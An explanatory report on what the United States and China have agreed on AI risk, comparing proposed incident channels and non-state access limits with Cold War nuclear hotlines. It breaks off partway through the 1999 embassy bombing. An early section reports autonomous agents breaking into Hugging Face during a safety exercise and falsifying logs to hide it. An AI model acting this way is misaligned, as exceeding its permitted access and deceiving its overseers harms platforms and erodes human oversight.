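# AI hotlines, limits on non-state access and binding treaties: what rival states can agree

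## What lies between a binding AI treaty and no agreement?

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) can cooperate on its dangers without signing a treaty. They can hold talks, open a crisis line, warn each other of accidents, or pass domestic laws that keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and criminals. The United States and the Soviet Union took many such steps on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading AI models, began taking a few on AI in the mid-2020s.

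The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of military and economic strength, and neither trusts the other to hold back. Yet winning the AI race would not protect either from an accident. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They ran on models from the American company OpenAI and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Suppose such agents had entered a Chinese power grid instead. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

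The other shared fear is AI-assisted terrorism or crime. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan is most concerned that AI tools without safeguards could guide a non-expert through obtaining materials and making a pathogen. Chan is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and wrote the essay for a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese specialists.

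A treaty that limited AI itself might reduce both dangers, but few observers expect one. Chan told the AFP news agency in November 2026 that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. The Center for American Progress, another Washington research institute, had also warned against expecting a treaty from the official dialogue planned for September. But with no agreement, each side must guess the other's intentions during an emergency.

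### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with weapons. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. Open-weight models no longer lag far behind the frontier. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the American frontier (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

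A non-state actor is a person or group not acting under a state's authority. The term covers AI companies and universities, but proposals to limit "non-state access" are aimed at malicious users, whom Chan lists as individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organizations. The category's boundaries are unclear because, as Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, points out, companies, research communities and independent developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use.

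A confidence-building measure is a step rivals take to reduce misunderstanding, usually by sharing information, without limiting what either may build. Crisis lines are the best-known example, and inviting foreign observers to a military exercise is another. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) explains why such measures are attractive for a fast-moving technology: fewer parties have to bargain, governments stake less of their credibility than on a formal treaty, and they can revise or drop a measure that stops making sense.

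A political commitment is a public promise by a government that carries no legal duty. For example, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A binding regime is an agreement that creates legal duties, normally with means to check compliance and respond to breaches. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, describes how law-like a regime is along three dimensions: obligation (whether the parties have a legal duty), precision (how exactly the rules describe the required conduct) and delegation (how far the parties let someone else interpret and apply the rules). A treaty can be high in obligation but low in precision,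 which would matter a great deal if it required states to report AI "incidents" without defining them.

### Binding force, verification and restraint

Debates about AI agreements often merge three separate questions into a single scale from weak to strong: whether a commitment is legally binding, whether the other side can verify it, and whether it restrains what a state is able to do. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates them. In his account, the depth of an obligation varies by degree, from ratifying what states already do to requiring deep changes of policy. Monitoring also varies by degree, from no review to institutions that check compliance, but a commitment is either legally binding or not.

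Nuclear history has clear cases of each property without the others. On 31 May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement on missile launches (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*). Each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. For a submarine launch, the launch area can be given as a quarter of the ocean. The agreement has no expiry date, and a party must give twelve months' written notice to leave. Its six articles do not limit how many missiles either side may build, test or deploy, or provide for inspection. Even so, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), Washington and Moscow still observe it because a test launch mistaken for an attack could start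 a nuclear war.

The American negotiators had proposed the 1988 agreement as a confidence-building measure. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, calls such measures "voluntary by definition", meaning that a government is free to refuse them. Once a government signs a measure with legal force, however, it has to comply until it withdraws.

Voluntary pledges can restrain states a great deal. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its nuclear forces unilaterally and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives covered tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. They were politically but not legally binding and could not be verified (Corin, *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*). The American nuclear stockpile fell by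 half between 1990 and 1994, its largest cut in so short a time (Koch, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, 2018).

The pledges explain only part of that fall, because the count starts before Bush spoke and the Cold War was already ending. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, note that both governments also wanted to save money, Moscow even more than Washington. The episode therefore shows that a promise without legal force can accompany deep cuts when both sides already want to make them. It is much weaker evidence about rivals who are both still building up, as the United States and China are in AI. Sokov and Potter also note that the speed of the initiatives had a drawback, since they included no exchange of data that would have let either side confirm what the other had done.

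Whether a commitment can be verified also does not depend on whether it is legally binding. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its parties and bans an entire class of weapon, yet Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, observes that a system for verifying it has proved elusive. Conversely, when Gorbachev declared a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, no treaty gave anyone a right to inspect, but other states could watch for explosions with their own instruments. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, note that a state acting alone can also choose to demonstrate its compliance, though it can reverse its policy just as freely.

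The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI creates no legal duty, and neither side can easily check what happens inside the other's command posts. It covers how armed forces use AI, not how capable their models become. Turning it into a treaty would make it legally binding, but would not make it easier to verify or extend it to model capabilities.

### A ladder of steps

American and Chinese specialists have proposed dozens of measures on AI. Most fit into six levels, ordered by how much a state gives up.

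| Step | What a state gives up | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials' time, and some political cover at home | What the other side fears, and whom to ask about it |
| Shared definitions | The freedom to relabel an event after it happens | Which events the other side regards as dangerous |
| Hotline | The excuse that nobody could reach it | The other side's own account of a crisis, if it answers |
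| Notification duties | Secrecy about the events on an agreed list | That such an event has happened or is about to, without having to ask |
| Parallel national rules | Some of its own companies' freedom | What the other state demands of its companies, though not how strictly it enforces this |
| Verified limits | Part of a capability, and some secrecy toward inspectors | Evidence that the other side is keeping within the limit |

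Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists an official dialogue on military uses of AI first among its options. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former US defense official replying to Sisson, wants the two countries to agree on what separates an "intentional disruption of function" from an accidental or unauthorized one. Without that agreement, one country may call during a crisis to report an accident that the other classes as an attack.

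States can choose what to report over a hotline, but under a notification duty they agree in advance which events they must report and when. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests that for AI these events could include major training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. Reporting them would put a state at a greater disadvantage than reporting accidents, since a competitor could learn something about the progress of its research from news of a large training run.

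Under parallel national rules, each government regulates its own companies without a joint text, and the rules are similar enough that a terrorist gains nothing by switching from an American model to a Chinese one. Chan proposes common guidelines on what models may output about cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Verified limits on AI, the most demanding option, would require each side to open sensitive systems to the other's scrutiny, and software is much harder to inspect than missiles.

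The ladder ranks agreements by how demanding they are and does not predict the order in which states will reach them. The 1988 launch agreement began near the top, as part of a larger treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State, Ronald Reagan proposed launch notification in 1982 for the talks on reducing strategic weapons, and negotiators wrote it into the draft treaty. In May 1988 the two governments signed it separately while the rest of the treaty remained unfinished. A higher rung also does not always carry more legal force, since a state can accept a legal duty to notify while making only a political promise to limit its forces.

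### Why two of the steps pass for easy

Specialists who want early results tend to recommend a hotline and limits on non-state access. Shoker and colleagues observe that governments resist security agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities, and resist even more any limit on those capabilities without a guarantee that adversaries will accept the same. A hotline avoids both problems because it lets each side keep building whatever it likes and decide during the call how much to disclose. Ruhl argues that an AI hotline may also be politically feasible because experts in both countries have already expressed support for similar confidence-building measures. He adds that the two governments could start on one without immediately addressing delicate subjects such as export controls on advanced chips.

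Limits on non-state access are meant to restrain third parties, not the states that agree to them. Zheng Lefeng, another respondent to Chan, argues that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, and that neither country has to constrain the other's AI development. The same cyberattack or pathogen could harm both countries, so neither loses ground to the other if a terrorist attack fails. Xiao likewise calls preventing such misuse the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation".

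Both arguments are plausible, but they concern how easily governments can agree, and a measure that is easy to sign may be hard to operate. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defense secretary called his counterpart on an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. A government also has to know about an incident before it can report one. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, expects both countries to need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on a threshold for calling each other. If he is right,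 even a hotline that restrains nobody would be useful only if companies in both countries had new reporting duties.

The claim that access limits fall only on third parties has a similar gap. A rule against publishing a dangerous model's weights withholds them from everyone, not just terrorists, and first restricts the company that wanted to publish them. Such a rule would probably restrict Chinese developers, who release many of the strongest open-weight models, more than American developers who sell access to closed ones. A measure that looks neutral between the two governments could therefore shift the competition between them. Qi raises the related objection that broad access limits may block legitimate uses in poorer countries and widen the technology gap. Zheng, too, doubts that two governments are enough, since malicious users can move to whichever country regulates least.

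Xiao suggests that the effects of AI on children, jobs and education may be less politically sensitive subjects than these, though cooperation there would do little about an accident or an attack. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on.

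## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have no AI treaty, and no jointly signed text on AI between them is publicly known. Evidence of what they have agreed comes mostly from what each government publishes and what its officials tell reporters. After a summit, each side usually issues a readout (its own summary of the talks) and sometimes a fact sheet listing results. When both governments put the same point in writing, they very probably agreed on it. Remarks to reporters are weaker evidence, since an official may be describing a hope or one side's impression of a conversation, and the other government need not confirm or deny it. Several of the boldest claims about US–China cooperation on AI in 2026 are based only on such remarks.

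### Talks under Biden, 2023–2024

Official talks on AI go back to November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In separate readouts, Washington called the discussions "candid and constructive" and Beijing used similar words. But American officials had complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials had objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips.

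The two governments had also sent different kinds of delegation. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the technology agencies. Geopolitechs infers that the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks, while China mainly wanted a cooperative project that would steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had done. China also wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance, which the United States did not endorse.

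The governments agreed to hold a second session, but there is no public sign that they held one before Biden left office in January 2025. The disagreements at Geneva probably contributed, though neither readout shows that they were the cause. The change of president also mattered. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving a dialogue on AI safety and says that chip controls dominated the two countries' dealings on AI.

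In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, their last in-person meeting during Biden's presidency. The White House then announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment did not cover conventional weapons, and it left both armed forces free to use AI in the warning and intelligence systems that inform a nuclear decision.

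### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced this by then, so the American account came from television interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces.

When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he answered "That could be", then added that guardrails were hard to discuss "when we are competing with each other", but said he wanted some. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

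Bessent did not explain what the protocol would require or whether it would be in writing. To "get ahold of" a model could mean stealing its weights, buying access to it or downloading an open-weight release, and each would need a different rule. In the same interview he praised American AI companies for working with the government and said that "everything has been voluntary". If the protocol were also voluntary, it would depend on companies' willingness to follow it.

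That summer, former officials made the case for the dialogue more as a source of intelligence than as a way to set rules. They argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials could learn the same about the United States, so each delegation has a reason to listen more than it talks.

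### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first session took place during trade talks in New York. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the idea. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). The Chinese side described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Beijing had used similar language about Geneva.

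China's Commerce Ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, whereas the officials now in charge also negotiate tariffs. These officials are more senior and meet more often, so a proposal can reach the presidents within days, as the one for the alert system did. But a trade dispute could now delay the talks on AI safety.

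Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own account of the results. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes its passages on AI. The Chinese wording below comes from *Urgent* (2026), an English bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua.

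| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
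| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a new term |

The two texts match in substance, so the dialogue and the channel are the best-documented results of 2026. Both texts also refer to the next meeting, so both governments apparently count the New York talks as the first session.

The clearest disagreement is over what to call the technology. According to the White House, China accepted the term "super intelligence", but Chinese sources kept using "artificial intelligence". Two months later, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), still called the talks the "China–US AI dialogue". Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, "SI incidents" and "AI-related incidents" probably cover the same events. A government that wanted to avoid reporting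 a failure in an ordinary AI system could still argue that the American phrase covers only the most advanced systems.

The dates also differ slightly. "By November" would allow an earlier meeting, while the Chinese text names the month. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting as late as December.

Both accounts are short. The Chinese statement filled one page and was light on details, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The published wording leaves most of the working rules for the channel open:

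- Neither government has defined an incident. As Berkowitz notes, it is unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel. Nothing in the texts settles, for example, whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face.
- Nobody has said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
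- There are no deadlines. Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but the published wording gives neither a time limit for a warning nor a date for opening the channel.
- The duties after an alert are also missing. The quoted passages do not require the receiving government to acknowledge a message, or the sender to answer questions, investigate or shut anything down.
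- It is not clear whether a government may use the channel to ask about an incident that it suspects the other side caused.

The 1988 missile launch agreement settled comparable points for launches. Specialists have proposed ways to settle them for AI, but neither the United States nor China has publicly adopted any of these proposals.

At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

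On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel and was willing to keep talking to the United States as well (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China had taken the same position at the time of the Geneva talks.

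### The Shenzhen summit, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next summit, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He had also used the phrase "best practices" in May, but about keeping models from non-state actors. The Reuters report on the November speech does not mention non-state actors.

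Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after the United States tightened its chip restrictions. Three inconsistent accounts of what they agreed on AI followed.

In China's readout, issued the same day, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control at all times (HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*). The readout also includes a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The sentence on human control records only what Xi urged and is not part of that joint pledge. The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg's report appeared.

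Bessent gave the second account on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Taken literally, the first rule would require a person to be involved in every military decision an AI system makes, including split-second ones in missile defense, while the second would allow full autonomy in anything short of a major action.

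Bessent did not say how much human involvement would be enough. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have not decided which actions count as major or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent said that the understanding included other safeguards and that competition over AI would not affect it, according to 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, citing Reuters. The article does not identify those safeguards. Bessent also argued that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

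Trump gave the third account at the White House on the same day, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI. Nobody announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country, according to the NPR report in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone had changed from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He still did not support international rules, and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An arrangement between two countries might be compatible with that position, but he did not explain how.

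The three accounts may well describe one conversation. Bessent may have presented Xi's remark about human control as a rule on military decisions, and Trump may have presented it as guardrails. But the Chinese readout supports only the general aim. Centrum.cz points out that the readout does not mention specific limits on military systems, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the rule Bessent described. The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons was narrower but better documented, because the White House had announced it.

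No known published document therefore supports the American claims from 2026 about a protocol on non-state actors, a rule on military decisions and joint guardrails. Beijing may have agreed to all three in private, but until it confirms them, the claims are evidence of what American officials believed or wanted, not of what China has promised.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

There is no evidence that the dialogue session due in November took place. 聯合新聞網, the only outlet known to have given an exact date, reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism, with their teams discussing the agenda and participants online and in person. No account of the session or notice of a postponement has since surfaced from either government or the press. Bessent and Chinese state media both described the September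 talks within about a day, so a second meeting at the same level would probably have left some public trace, though a smaller meeting of officials might not have.

Washington might also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Bessent said before the summit that it would advance the dialogue, and a conversation there would meet the American deadline of "by November". The 财新网 caption, dated five days after the summit, still lists the next dialogue for November, which suggests that its editors did not think the promised exchange had already happened. But this is weak evidence, because the caption mostly restates the September agreement.

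There is also no public evidence that the incident channel was operating more than two months after the Washington summit. On 10 November Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to establish it, and the next day Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster, described it as something he hoped to build with China (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)). The reports on Shenzhen do not mention an opening, and neither government is known to have announced a contact office, a test message or a real alert.

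Contacts between the two militaries were further along. Their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval and air safety talks took place in Shanghai the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The report does not connect either meeting to AI. If an AI system had caused a military emergency that month, the two governments would probably have had to rely on their existing communication channels.

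There is even less public evidence of the protocol on non-state actors. No text of it is known, and the AI passages of both September statements, as quoted in the press, do not mention the subject. The two governments may have folded it into the planned exchange on testing, since a test before release can show whether a model would help someone make a weapon. They may equally have dropped it, and neither government is known to have said which.

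The next opportunity was the G20 summit of major economies at Trump's golf resort near Miami. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States was cutting back the G20's own agenda and treating the event as a setting for the two presidents. They planned to meet there on 14 and 15 December, and the expected topics included AI regulation, trade and Taiwan, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor site that relays the South China Morning Post. As of early December, no published plan committed the two sides to completing the channel or the guardrails at the meeting. Trade had a firmer deadline, because several suspended tariffs and export controls were due to return on 10 January 2027.

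## When have crisis hotlines worked, and when have they failed?

Neither government has published working rules for the incident channel agreed in September 2026, so older crisis links are the best available guide to how it might perform. The United States has built such links with Moscow and Beijing. Moscow used its link in several crises, once to threaten military action, while Beijing has often declined to talk until hours or days after a crisis began.

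### The Moscow–Washington link of 1963

Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958. Washington formally proposed one in April 1962 (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Talks had stalled by October, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by Western Union messenger. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that his staff could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. One long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were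 too slow.

The two governments signed a memorandum on the link on 20 June 1963. The State Department's account, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, describes a telegraph cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each end had a teletype, a machine that sends and prints typed messages. Each government had to keep its part of the link running at all times and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The United States saw no need to list every situation in which the leaders might use the link.

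The negotiators chose written messages over phone calls because a leader speaking under pressure might lose his temper or phrase something badly, and an interpreter might make it worse. Writing also gave both sides time to think. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, operators tested the link every day, starting on 30 August 1963 with a sentence about a quick brown fox that used every letter on the keyboard. That November the United States used it to officially inform Moscow of President John F. Kennedy's assassination (eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*).

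### The link in use, 1967 and 1973

The Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan, is the only crisis whose hotline messages are readily available to researchers. Simon and Simon examined each message and found that neither Washington nor Moscow used the link in the three weeks before the war, although Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as an act of war. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first message on 5 June, hours after the fighting began. It expressed a general wish for peace and could have been sent just as well through an embassy. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow had drafted it in advance to play for time.

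Over six days Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages. On 6 June Johnson complained that Soviet media were accusing American forces of taking part in the war. US diplomats had already made the same complaint to little effect, but Moscow took it more seriously when it arrived over the hotline. The Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the attack on Egypt. The planes had not, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had dropped.

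The exchange of 8 June was closer to what the designers had intended. Johnson used the link to tell Kosygin about an attack on the USS *Liberty*, an American ship in the Mediterranean. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. According to the State Department's account, the link also prevented misunderstanding of American fleet movements during the war.

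Two days later Kosygin used the same machine to issue an ultimatum. Unless Israel stopped fighting, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Washington made no counter-threat and replied that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not intend to occupy Damascus, and the crisis passed. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed decisions in Washington, not to the link. They also found that its speed had a drawback. Moscow had sent a KGB officer to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention, but by the time they met, the leaders' exchange had made their conversation obsolete.

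Much less is documented about the hotline's use in 1973. The State Department reports only that the two sides used it again during that year's Arab–Israeli war. The most dangerous message of the war, Leonid Brezhnev's letter of 24 October suggesting that Soviet forces might act alone, reached Washington through Dobrynin, and the United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces. A historian interviewed in DW's *Ukraine war* argues that leaders relied on the ordinary telephone in both 1967 and 1973, but the declassified messages contradict him on 1967.

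### Routine channels after the hotline

The hotline carried whatever the leaders chose to send. Later agreements also required states to report particular events, and assigned the reporting to officials as part of their ordinary work.

The first was the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971, which grew out of talks on limiting strategic weapons. Both sides worried that an accident with a nuclear weapon could look like the start of an attack. Each agreed to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and to announce certain missile launches in advance. Urgent messages would go over the hotline, which the two governments agreed on the same day to upgrade with satellite circuits. Neither government is known to have published a list of its reports, so outsiders cannot tell how faithfully they complied.

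The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a far more common problem, harassment between Soviet and American warships and aircraft. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set out signals for maneuvering at close quarters. Naval attachés in the two capitals exchanged reports of collisions, and officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped. Deliberate confrontations still occurred, as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988. Ruhl cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, who described the agreement as a model for managing China's competition with the United States.

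In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange standard notifications around the clock. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had campaigned for them because they feared that a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb could start a war. The centers opened in 1988 and took over the launch notices required by the earlier agreements, then the much larger volume of notifications under arms control treaties. The State Department runs the American center and the Defense Ministry runs the Russian one. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notifications the treaty required but said it would continue those required by the 1988 missile launch agreement.

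Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cyberattacks in June 2013, because a government that found hostile code in its networks might mistake a criminal's work for a state's. Their joint statement arranged for the two countries' computer emergency teams to exchange technical information regularly, allowed the risk reduction centers to carry urgent questions about cyber incidents, and set up a secure telephone line between senior White House and Kremlin officials. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the risk reduction centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. By then Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails, and the leaks were public. The message got through, but it is not known whether it deterred further interference. The channel was built to clear up misunderstandings, so it was of little use when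 Washington was already convinced that the act was deliberate.

### The record with China

The United States and China opened several channels of their own. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up regular meetings between officers on safety at sea and in the air. In April 1998 the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. In February 2008 they agreed on the Defense Telephone Link between their military leaders, and they added video to it in 2015.

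People judge the 1998 maritime agreement differently because they expected different things from it. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*, 2023) that it was supposed to let the American commander in the Pacific reach his Chinese equivalent quickly, and that it "didn't work". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, treat it as evidence that the two countries can sustain a regular, narrow dialogue on shared risks. Both can be right, because the agreement has worked better for holding meetings than for communicating in an emergency. But the meetings are vulnerable too. China canceled them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

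The 2008 agreement on the Defense Telephone Link gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond to a request for a call, but nothing in it stops officials from talking immediately, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Writers on the link, including Elmgren and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, often say instead that a call needs 48 hours' notice. The delay comes from the procedure. One side asks for a call, the other agrees, they schedule it and then they talk, and each stage needs approval in Beijing (Rinaldi, *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, 2024).

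Elmgren and Koh also write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in 1999 and 2001, and that China left the defense link dormant in 2022 and 2023, though the evidence is uneven.

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. President Bill Clinton made it known that he wanted to speak to President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not answer the request and the hotline went unused, the Los Angeles Times reported that week in *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). Jiang did speak to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, over the line between Moscow and Beijing. Clinton reached Jiang on 14 May, six days after the bombing, according to HISTORY.com's *President Clinton apologizes to Chinese leader for embassy bombing*.

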